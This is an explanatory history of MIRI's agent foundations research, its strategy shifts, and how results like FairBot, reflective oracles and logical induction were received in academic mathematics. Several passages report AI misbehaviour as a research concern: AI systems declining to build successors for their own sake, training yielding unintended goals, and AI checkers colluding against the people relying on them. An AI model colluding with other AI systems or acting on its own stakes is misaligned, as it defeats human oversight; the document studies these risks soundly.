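He concluded that developers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they did not, they could safely leave it to a human-level AI. He conceded that nobody yet understood how a reasoner learns which sources to trust.

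The argument starts with an AI system that already shares our values, so it is a good reason to work on building such a system first, as Christiano wanted to do. But it offers no protection if the first system able to design successors has other goals. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would itself have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people have reason to fear more capable AI. He expects AI systems able to improve themselves will probably avoid doing so, although some might not notice the danger and others might find a way to make their successors safe. Trust in a successor is thus still an open question, but Salib draws mostly on the literature about AI's risks to people, not on mathematical logic.

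### What the theory was supposed to do

People who disagreed about relevance often had different uses for the research in mind. Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) distinguished four cases for the research, which the table summarises.

| Case | What the theory would do | What this assumes | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Help somewhat with safety | Some results are relevant | The work might speed up AI more than it helps safety |
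| Deconfusion | Make people less confused about reasoning and agency | Safety is hopeless while the confusion lasts, and even a rough theory helps | Other research also reduces confusion, and a rough theory is too far from real systems |
| Precise specification | Let people build at least one safe system from the theory | An exact theory exists, and builders can use it | Good reasoning may be messy, and the theory may cost too much to use |
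| Prediction | Show roughly what any advanced AI system will do | One exact theory covers every kind of system | The same as for precise specification |

Precise specification requires a theory that works for some safe system, which developers would then have to choose to build. Prediction is much harder because the theory must work for every system, including neural networks built without the theory in mind, but it would be useful however people built AI. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for the prediction case, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI researchers. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, did argue for it.

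Dewey's objections apply to a theory meant to describe real systems. Rice and Manheim quote his worry that the axioms would be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system". This counts against using the theory for precise specification and prediction, but MIRI's researchers usually defended their work as deconfusion. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now it was possible.

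Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this was not enough, because an imprecise theory can be useful when people apply it directly, but they can't build further theories on it. Economists have tried to build theories in this way, explaining inflation and recessions by starting with what individual people want. Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support even two further levels of theory. If he is right, someone could understand logical induction perfectly and still be no closer to a safe AI design.

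### How MIRI changed course

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a research programme on machine learning. It said deep learning had shown how powerful and general fairly simple methods could be, so it wanted to study what would happen if similar methods produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at general reasoning. LaVictoire, Critch and Taylor, half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on this for at least a year.

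The programme covered eight research problems, all about AI that carries out limited tasks. One was how to make a system notice when its training has not settled an answer. For example, a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and scenes without tanks only on sunny days should ask its operators about a tank in sunshine. Another was how to teach a system what a burrito is so that it makes ordinary burritos and not absurdly small ones. In slides from that August, MIRI listed the assumptions that AGI might arrive within 20 years and might be much like existing machine learning. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought agent foundations was least likely to help in that case.

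MIRI held workshops on machine learning until April 2017, but the programme soon lost the people who had started it. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that LaVictoire and Taylor had left, and by November MIRI listed Critch under UC Berkeley. The four new full-time researchers included Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom MIRI (2016) had assigned to the older agenda the year before. The newsletter linked a shift in research priorities to these staff changes.

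MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explained that its researchers had also changed their methods, and in decision theory now used probability and fixed-point theorems where they had once used provability. Most of their progress on how an agent can trust its successor had come from these newer methods. They agreed to that extent with critics who thought proof was the wrong focus, but they were still studying ideal reasoners.

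MIRI also began new research that it did not intend to publish, at least until late 2017. *2017 in Review* (2018) said this work was better suited to experiments with code, but that agent foundations was still a major focus. MIRI had not accepted deep learning. One of the new work's main aims, according to the 2018 update, was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would let people see how a system reached its results. Soares thought that a system built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to make safe, even if researchers made it much more robust. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to logic. Soares warned that people who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't like the new work either.

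In the same update, MIRI announced that most of its results would stay private unless it decided otherwise, because explaining them took time and some might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic, which tracks how large a rounding error could be, makes calculations safer but no faster, so publishing something like it would do no harm. But probability theory helped people invent machine learning, even though one can now build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. He could not tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

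Soares expected this policy to cost MIRI useful feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. It also prevented outside mathematicians from checking much of the work. For example, he said he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually."

When MIRI reported in December 2020 that the main new project had largely failed, Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI's assessment applied to the research begun in 2017, not to agent foundations, which had produced what MIRI considered its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Kosoy and Alex Appel were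 working on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

In 2023 MIRI began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI (2024) said that policy and communications would probably now come before research. It thought safety researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, but that the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to consider the danger. In August 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of this change, and that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month. He continued to study how agents can trust their successors, and his results on agents that use probabilities appeared in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

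### Why priorities moved

Funders' doubts explain the least about why priorities moved. According to MIRI's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, Holden Karnofsky, later Open Philanthropy's executive director, began by telling MIRI's leaders that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad parts of its strategy seemed. MIRI still published its agent foundations agenda a year later. The advisers did influence the machine learning programme. MIRI credited Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the programme's first ideas, and thanked Amodei, Steinhardt and Olah for discussing them.

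MIRI was not short of money when it changed course. Its budget grew from $1.75 million in 2016 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million of its support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, published by Open Philanthropy, lists later grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. In late 2019, MIRI wrote that donations had helped it double its research team in two years. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI's fundraising success allowed it to try new directions and made it easier to keep results private. Funding therefore seems to have enabled the change rather than forced it.

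The success of deep learning was the stated reason for the 2016 programme, but it does not directly explain the next change, because the new research was an attempt to avoid deep learning.

It is harder to judge whether results were slow, because MIRI's own scores do not show agent foundations falling behind in 2016. Soares rated progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared the ratings with his earlier predictions.

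| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning by agents that are part of the world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a successor | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the machine learning programme came under the last two headings, where progress fell short. The three areas of agent foundations did as well as he had predicted or better. We can't judge the quality of the work from these scores, since MIRI was marking itself, but they are useful evidence about its motives. Disappointment, along with the departures, is therefore a plausible reason for dropping the machine learning programme, but disappointment doesn't plausibly explain why MIRI moved effort away from agent foundations in 2017.

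Soares gave a different reason in 2018. He was concerned that work on agent foundations could not grow quickly enough, because MIRI knew how to speed it up only by finding an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new research. By 2020 he thought the new work was too slow as well.

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and they cited this in the strategy update as a reason to change research priorities. One reason for their conclusion was AlphaGo, a program that learned to beat the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. On average, the researchers now gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035, although they still thought there was a medium to high chance that it would take longer. In 2020 Soares said he had lost hope in the new project partly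 because its progress was slow compared with how soon AGI might arrive. In 2024 MIRI made a similar judgement about safety research as a whole.

Shorter timelines, combined with the pace of the work, therefore best explain the changes from 2017 on. MIRI expected AGI sooner in large part because of deep learning's successes.

### The old forecasts in 2026

Learned systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems. This does not clearly support MIRI's interest in proof, because the same systems also write letters and plan projects, usually without a proof that their choices are right. When they prove a theorem, a neural network suggests the proof and a separate, much simpler program checks every line, so anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust the checker but not the network. Checking finished proofs one at a time also avoids the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent has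 to approve proofs it hasn't seen.

This supports the premise of the adviser who expected real AI systems to use rules of thumb and so avoid the paradoxes of logic. It is also consistent with Soares's 2016 forecast that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. Soares and the critics disagreed about whether a theory stated in logic would still help people understand such systems, and the success of learned theorem-provers does not settle that question.

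Developers make successors in a way that is closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's, in which a program rewrites itself over and over. A successor is usually a new model that a company trains and tests before release, so people can compare it with the previous model, as Christiano suggested. His other premise is in more doubt, because developers cannot yet confidently show that the AI systems helping with this work share their values.

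Dewey was right that training on human examples and human approval would suit the AI systems people built. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. He also hoped these methods would give people good reason to be confident in advanced systems, but so far they have not.

Deep learning has advanced further without MIRI's theory than the theory's supporters might have wished. This bears out the advisers' premise about how advanced AI would develop, although their 20-year period does not end until 2036. It also bears out one of MIRI's fears. Soares wrote in 2018 that people could reach AGI without a clear idea of what they were doing, since human intelligence had evolved without anyone designing it. He worried that training could produce an AI system with goals its developers had not intended, much as humans were selected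 for having descendants but invented birth control.

Of the four cases for the research, the one based on precise specification has weakened the most, because it depended on developers building a system from the theory, and they have trained their systems instead. Nobody has a theory that predicts what any neural network will do, though one would be even more useful now than in 2016. The deconfusion case is largely unaffected, since it never required developers to use the theorems.

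## What entered academic mathematics and what did not

A result has entered an academic field when people in that field treat it as part of the field. Signs of this are that a refereed journal or conference in the field has published it, that people with no ties to MIRI have used it in their own proofs, and that textbooks or doctoral theses teach it. Use by outsiders is the best sign, because referees can accept a correct theorem that nobody goes on to use.

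By these standards, MIRI's work has done best in game theory and in the theory of prediction and learning, which belong mainly to economics and theoretical computer science. It has had little effect on mathematical logic, where much of it started.

### Programs that read each other's code

Program equilibrium was already an academic subject when MIRI's researchers took it up. In his preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch mentions that Peters and Szentes had studied players written as formulas of arithmetic that refer to each other's code numbers. The work on FairBot therefore answered a question that specialists already had. The answer was also surprising. Critch wrote that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what two FairBots with a high proof limit would do, and that all of them, himself included, got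 it wrong at first.

In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell published a list of open problems about such programs. One was what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, their program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, and both have the same limit on proof length. Researchers at ETH Zürich, Oxford and other institutions solved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*:

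1. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code, you get CupodBot's code.
2. The proof system treats the two moves alike, so the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length.
3. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The swap turns that statement into "FairBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
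4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had a proof that it cooperates. This is impossible if the system proves only truths.
5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for any proof limit. But it depends on a specially designed proof system, whose axioms leave open which move has code 0 and which has code 1. In a system that fixes the codes, step 2 might fail, so the problem is not solved for every system Critch and colleagues had in mind. The researchers also refuted one of the examples in the 2022 paper and checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant.

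They then studied programs that know only part of each other's code. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. For example, if the opponent can only test a program on a fixed list of inputs, the program's owner can make it defect on all the others. They proved that equilibria in which nobody randomises then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They considered this a danger because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could cooperate against the people relying on them.

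Oesterheld published his alternative to proof in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 2019. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. It ends only when a program cooperates outright, and each earlier step copies that move, so both programs cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, someone who submits DefectBot instead gets an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, which is less than the 2 they would get by cooperating. However, DefectBot can still exploit this program 5% of the time, whereas it can never exploit FairBot.

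*Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites the FairBot paper, as well as Critch and Oesterheld. In the acknowledgements, its authors thank Davide Grossi of the University of Groningen for an introduction to computational game theory, so they seem to have found the subject through a university rather than through MIRI.

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on the subject and uses FairBot as the main example for logicians and game theorists. Levine also describes simulation and reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have worked out which equilibria it can achieve.

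Levine also poses a problem about Löb's theorem. If a proof of "if P is provable, then P" has k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A good bound would help show how high FairBot's limit must be before two copies cooperate, which Critch's theorem does not specify. As a first case, Levine suggests verifying, for a specific proof system, a growth condition that Critch's theorem requires, and then using "the repaired cooperation argument". The word "repaired" suggests that someone has found a gap in the published argument. If so, the referees missed it, but other people are now reading the proof closely.

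### Reflective oracles in the theory of prediction

Researchers applied reflective oracles to the theory of universal prediction, which Marcus Hutter had developed around Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor learns from computable hypotheses, but its forecasts are harder to compute than they are, so a new hypothesis built from those forecasts may fall outside the class it covers. Giving every program a more powerful oracle of the usual kind doesn't solve this, because the predictor for those programs is again harder to compute than they are. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's forecasts can be used like any other hypothesis in the class.

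Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor presented a version of this idea at a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. Ten years later, Cole Wyeth and Hutter returned to it with Leike and Taylor, who had both worked on the 2016 grain of truth paper. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs strategies for games. It also describes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, which answers a question from a 2023 paper. The idea therefore has a place in Hutter's field, but two of its original developers were still involved.

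Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, used reflective oracles to study predictors that face patterns they can only partly explain. Wyeth was one of the project's mentors. Imagine a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no rule that a computer could discover. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this pattern, although a corrected version learns it. Kusum's argument shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it too:

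1. Consider the hypothesis that even bits repeat the previous bit and that odd bits have whatever probabilities the predictor gives them.
2. Because of the oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class. Suppose its weight is 2⁻²⁰.
3. The predictor then gives any sequence at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it.
4. The two agree about the odd bits, so those probabilities cancel out. The hypothesis gives every actual even bit a probability of 1. If we multiply together the probabilities the predictor gave to those even bits, the result is therefore never below 2⁻²⁰.
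5. Whenever the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less, this product falls by at least half. That can happen at most 20 times.

Unlike logical induction's guarantees, this quantifies the mistakes, though it doesn't show when they will happen. The predictor is still an ideal that nobody can run exactly.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related device for learning among several agents. Its oracle answers questions about a predictor that itself consults the oracle. To prove that such an oracle exists, the paper looks for a self-consistent pair of oracle and predictor. Reflective oracles are thus useful in multi-agent learning, where the work does not depend on MIRI's account of why they matter for safety.

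### Logical induction and bounded rationality

The best example of later work on logical induction is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm sets prices but doesn't make decisions. The 2023 theory covers agents that repeatedly choose between options, such as bets on distant digits of π, when they can't calculate everything relevant.

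In this theory, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to keep testing every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and follow those whose recommendations earn the promised reward. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such agents learn to value a lottery at its average payoff, even if its results only look random. They also proved a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they play each other. One of the colleagues, Demski, was on MIRI's staff, so this is a collaboration between MIRI and academic computer scientists rather than independent use. Like the original, the theory describes behaviour in the long run.

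Levine suggests a different use. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it has proved what the program will do. It could use the probability a logical inductor currently assigns to "my opponent will cooperate". Nobody can say in general how accurate that probability is at a given step, so for now the suggestion is more a reason to study the question than a usable method.

### From optimal predictors to bandits

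The 2016 reviewers disagreed about a draft on optimal predictors by Vanessa Kosoy, who then published as Vadim Kosoy. Kosoy now works in the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa, and her research has moved closer to standard learning theory. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a version of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes the result.

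Usually, each of the learner's hypotheses fully specifies the probabilities of the outcomes. In a robust bandit problem, a hypothesis specifies them only partly, and an adversary can do anything consistent with the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak define the learner's regret as the difference between its total reward and that of someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

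For one class of these problems, they found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the problem's size and the number of rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds produce only about ten times the regret, and the average per round falls to about a tenth. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They also showed that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

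The algorithm needs to learn only what affects its rewards. Each hypothesis limits the average outcomes that are possible for each option, and the algorithm maintains a region of averages for which it has good evidence that they are possible. It expands the region when a batch of observations falls outside it. The algorithm may never discover possibilities that the adversary never uses, but these never affect its rewards.

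The result gives a limit on running time and a rate of improvement, as critics of logical induction wanted. It covers a much narrower class of problems than logical induction, and Kosoy and Pathak describe it as a small step. The paper builds on Kosoy's own earlier theory, and both researchers belong to the same independent laboratory, so this is not a case of outsiders adopting MIRI's work. But specialists can judge the result without first accepting a theory of AI safety, because the paper uses the usual measures of learning theory.

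Kosoy and Pathak consider the grain of truth problem still open "despite some recent progress using reflective oracles", while *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* presents it as solved. They seem to use different standards. Kosoy and Pathak want a "general and natural" class of strategies that contains its own learners. The reflective-oracle class is general, but a computer can only approximate it, so someone looking for practical learners could reasonably want more.

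### A question about topology

The reception of one pure mathematics question is easy to follow. Qiaochu Yuan asked in about 2014, and Garrabrant asked publicly in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), whether the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can be derived from a fixed-point theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere. MIRI's researchers kept using both kinds of theorem. Löb's theorem and FairBot's cooperation depend on self-reference, which Lawvere's theorem describes in general terms. Logical inductors and reflective oracles depend on Brouwer's theorem and its relatives, which are about continuous functions.

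Imagine a space of agents. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability that it will act when it meets any other agent. Small changes in either agent should make only small changes to this probability. Garrabrant asked whether there could be such a space in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent. If there is one, a short argument proves that every continuous function f from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself leaves some number unchanged:

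1. Consider this policy: on meeting an agent, find the probability p that it would act on meeting itself, then act with probability f(p).
2. The policy is continuous, so some agent has it.
3. When that agent meets itself, it acts with some probability p. According to its policy, this probability is also f(p).
4. So f(p) = p.

Sam Eisenstat showed that no one-to-one correspondence between agents and policies can be continuous in both directions. Another reader questioned whether the model suited agents at all. In Matching Pennies, a player's best choice jumps between heads and tails when the opponent's chance of playing heads passes one half, so no agent with a continuous policy can always choose best.

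In *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) argued that no space of agents is suitable for deriving Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's. Lawvere's proof shows how to find the fixed point, but no general method does this for Brouwer's theorem. The missing information would therefore have to come from the space of agents, and McCallum argued that it could not. He also proposed a way to derive Brouwer's theorem using two different notions of closeness for the same set of agents. He had earlier announced that a suitable space exists, but Alex Mennen pointed out a problem with that answer.

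McCallum named MIRI as the source of the question, so this is a clear case of an outside mathematician taking up one of its problems. His negative answer is less certain, because the proof is a single dense paragraph that relies on advanced set theory. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes his work and the extra conditions it needs, but it is not an independent check because it does not reproduce the proofs.

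No 2026 result, by people or by AI, seems to settle a question from the workshops. The CupodBot theorem comes closest, and the work on it involved generative AI tools, but it answers a question from 2022.

### The record by field

The table covers the main results from 2012 to 2020. "Preprint" includes drafts and technical reports that are not known to have appeared in a refereed venue.

| Result | Publication | Best example of later use |
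|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that obey a reflection principle | Preprint, 2013 | Campbell-Moore's thesis and 2015 article |
| Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle | Preprint, 2013 | Weaver's 2013 paper on assertibility |
| Limits on learning universal laws (Sawin and Demski) | Preprint, dated 2013 and released in 2014 | No clear example outside MIRI |
| FairBot and PrudentBot | Preprint, 2014 | *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* |
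| Reflection in HOL | Interactive Theorem Proving conference, 2015 | No clear example |
| Reflective oracles | Conference on Logic, Rationality and Interaction, 2015 | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* |
| Grain of truth | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference, 2016 | The 2025 paper by Wyeth and others, including two of the original authors |
| Inductive coherence; learning with unbounded delays | Preprints, 2016 | MIRI's own work on logical induction |
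| Logical induction | Preprint, 2016; short conference version, 2017 | The 2023 theory of bounded rationality, with one author from MIRI |
| Functional decision theory | Preprint, 2017; related article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Kocurek's work on impossible suppositions |
| Bounded Löb's theorem | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* |

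How a paper was published doesn't predict very well how much it was later used, or by whom. Outside researchers have used the FairBot paper, which circulated as a preprint, more than the HOL paper, which passed peer review and impressed its 2016 reviewer. Critch's theorem appeared in a leading logic journal, but the people who build on it mostly study games between programs.

Logicians who worked on nearby questions have mostly not used MIRI's theorems. Weaver had written about rational agents in 2013, but his 2025 paper on assertibility starts from the liar paradox and the philosopher Michael Dummett's ideas about truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies the limits of inductive logics that a computer can carry out, a subject very close to logical induction. It draws on Rudolf Carnap, Haim Gaifman and Ian Hacking but does not seem to cite Garrabrant. The missing citation fits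 this pattern, though it is weak evidence for it.

Evidence that academics adopted this work is hardest to find in teaching. Campbell-Moore's thesis discusses Christiano's probabilities, but no standard logic textbook seems to cover any of the results in the table.

### Would universities have helped?

In the 2016 discussion of which papers MIRI had sent for review, Gregory Lewis also addressed MIRI's belief that its strength was unusual mathematical intuition. He argued that outsiders could not see this strength unless MIRI turned it into good papers and earned the respect of other researchers. He thought this was also the most likely way for the research to have any effect, and that MIRI had achieved far too little of it for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year.

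MIRI's staff thought they had good reasons to work outside a university. One of Soares's colleagues said that a non-profit could choose problems that wouldn't lead to profits for a company or publications for an academic. If MIRI put itself under the same pressure to publish, it might as well be at a university. Soares added that many of its topics looked intractable or unimportant from the usual academic point of view.

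By the spring of 2016, MIRI had about six researchers and had released ten agenda papers since January 2015, a respectable number for a group that size. But few of its results reached journals, where specialists who had never heard of MIRI might have come across them. Lewis was right that this was a loss for MIRI, even if some of the papers were easy.

Working with university researchers seems to have helped MIRI publish in refereed venues. The refereed papers on decision theory, HOL, the grain of truth and reflective oracles each had a university co-author (Levinstein, Kumar, Leike and Christiano respectively), and Critch had moved to UC Berkeley by the time his theorem came out in a journal. The preprints of 2016 and 2017 came mostly from MIRI's own staff, though some earlier preprints had university co-authors. This pattern doesn't prove that the collaborations helped, because academics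 may have chosen the projects that were easiest to publish. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor also had their 2015 paper on reflective oracles and prediction accepted at the conference on artificial general intelligence without a university co-author.

The lack of courses was another disadvantage. Soares said that understanding some of the existing research on AI alignment took the equivalent of several university courses, but that there were no textbooks or curricula. He hoped to persuade a few researchers first and use their help to explain the rest. A university department would have had students to teach and some reason to write the textbook. MIRI's summer workshops introduced people to the problems, but they lasted only a few days, which was too short to replace a course.

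Some of the problems already belonged to established fields, so Soares's claim that they fit none is only partly true. Game theorists already studied program equilibrium and the grain of truth, and Hutter's field already studied universal prediction. MIRI's results spread best in those areas, even though MIRI was an outsider there too. The tiling problem belonged to no established field, and researchers outside MIRI have made much less use of the work on it. Levine adds that mathematicians partly decide where their subject's boundaries lie, and that they have weakened it by treating cryptography, statistics and computational complexity as other people's fields. Levine hopes they won't do the same with AI safety.

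Another possible explanation is that some of the subjects, such as self-referential probability and the logic behind the HOL project, have very few specialists. Even a professor's paper on them might have had few readers.

Many of the results also lacked a standard application. A game theorist can study FairBot in a new game, and a learning theorist can try to improve a regret bound, but it is harder to know what to do next with a proof that an ideal reasoner exists. This difficulty probably hindered logical induction more than its authors' lack of university posts did, since prominent mathematicians already knew about it.

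MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its new results private may explain why there was so little follow-up work. The people best placed to write journal versions, correct mistakes and work out examples were often busy with research they did not intend to publish. The decision cannot explain why people ignored papers that were already public.

After the 2016 reviews, one reader complained that the reviewers judged how hard the theorems were, when MIRI's real strength was building theories. One reviewer replied that you can't judge a definition separately from the theory people can build on it. By that test, reflective oracles are a good definition, because other researchers have used them to prove new theorems. Inductive coherence has led to little work outside logical induction, and a university affiliation would probably not have changed that.
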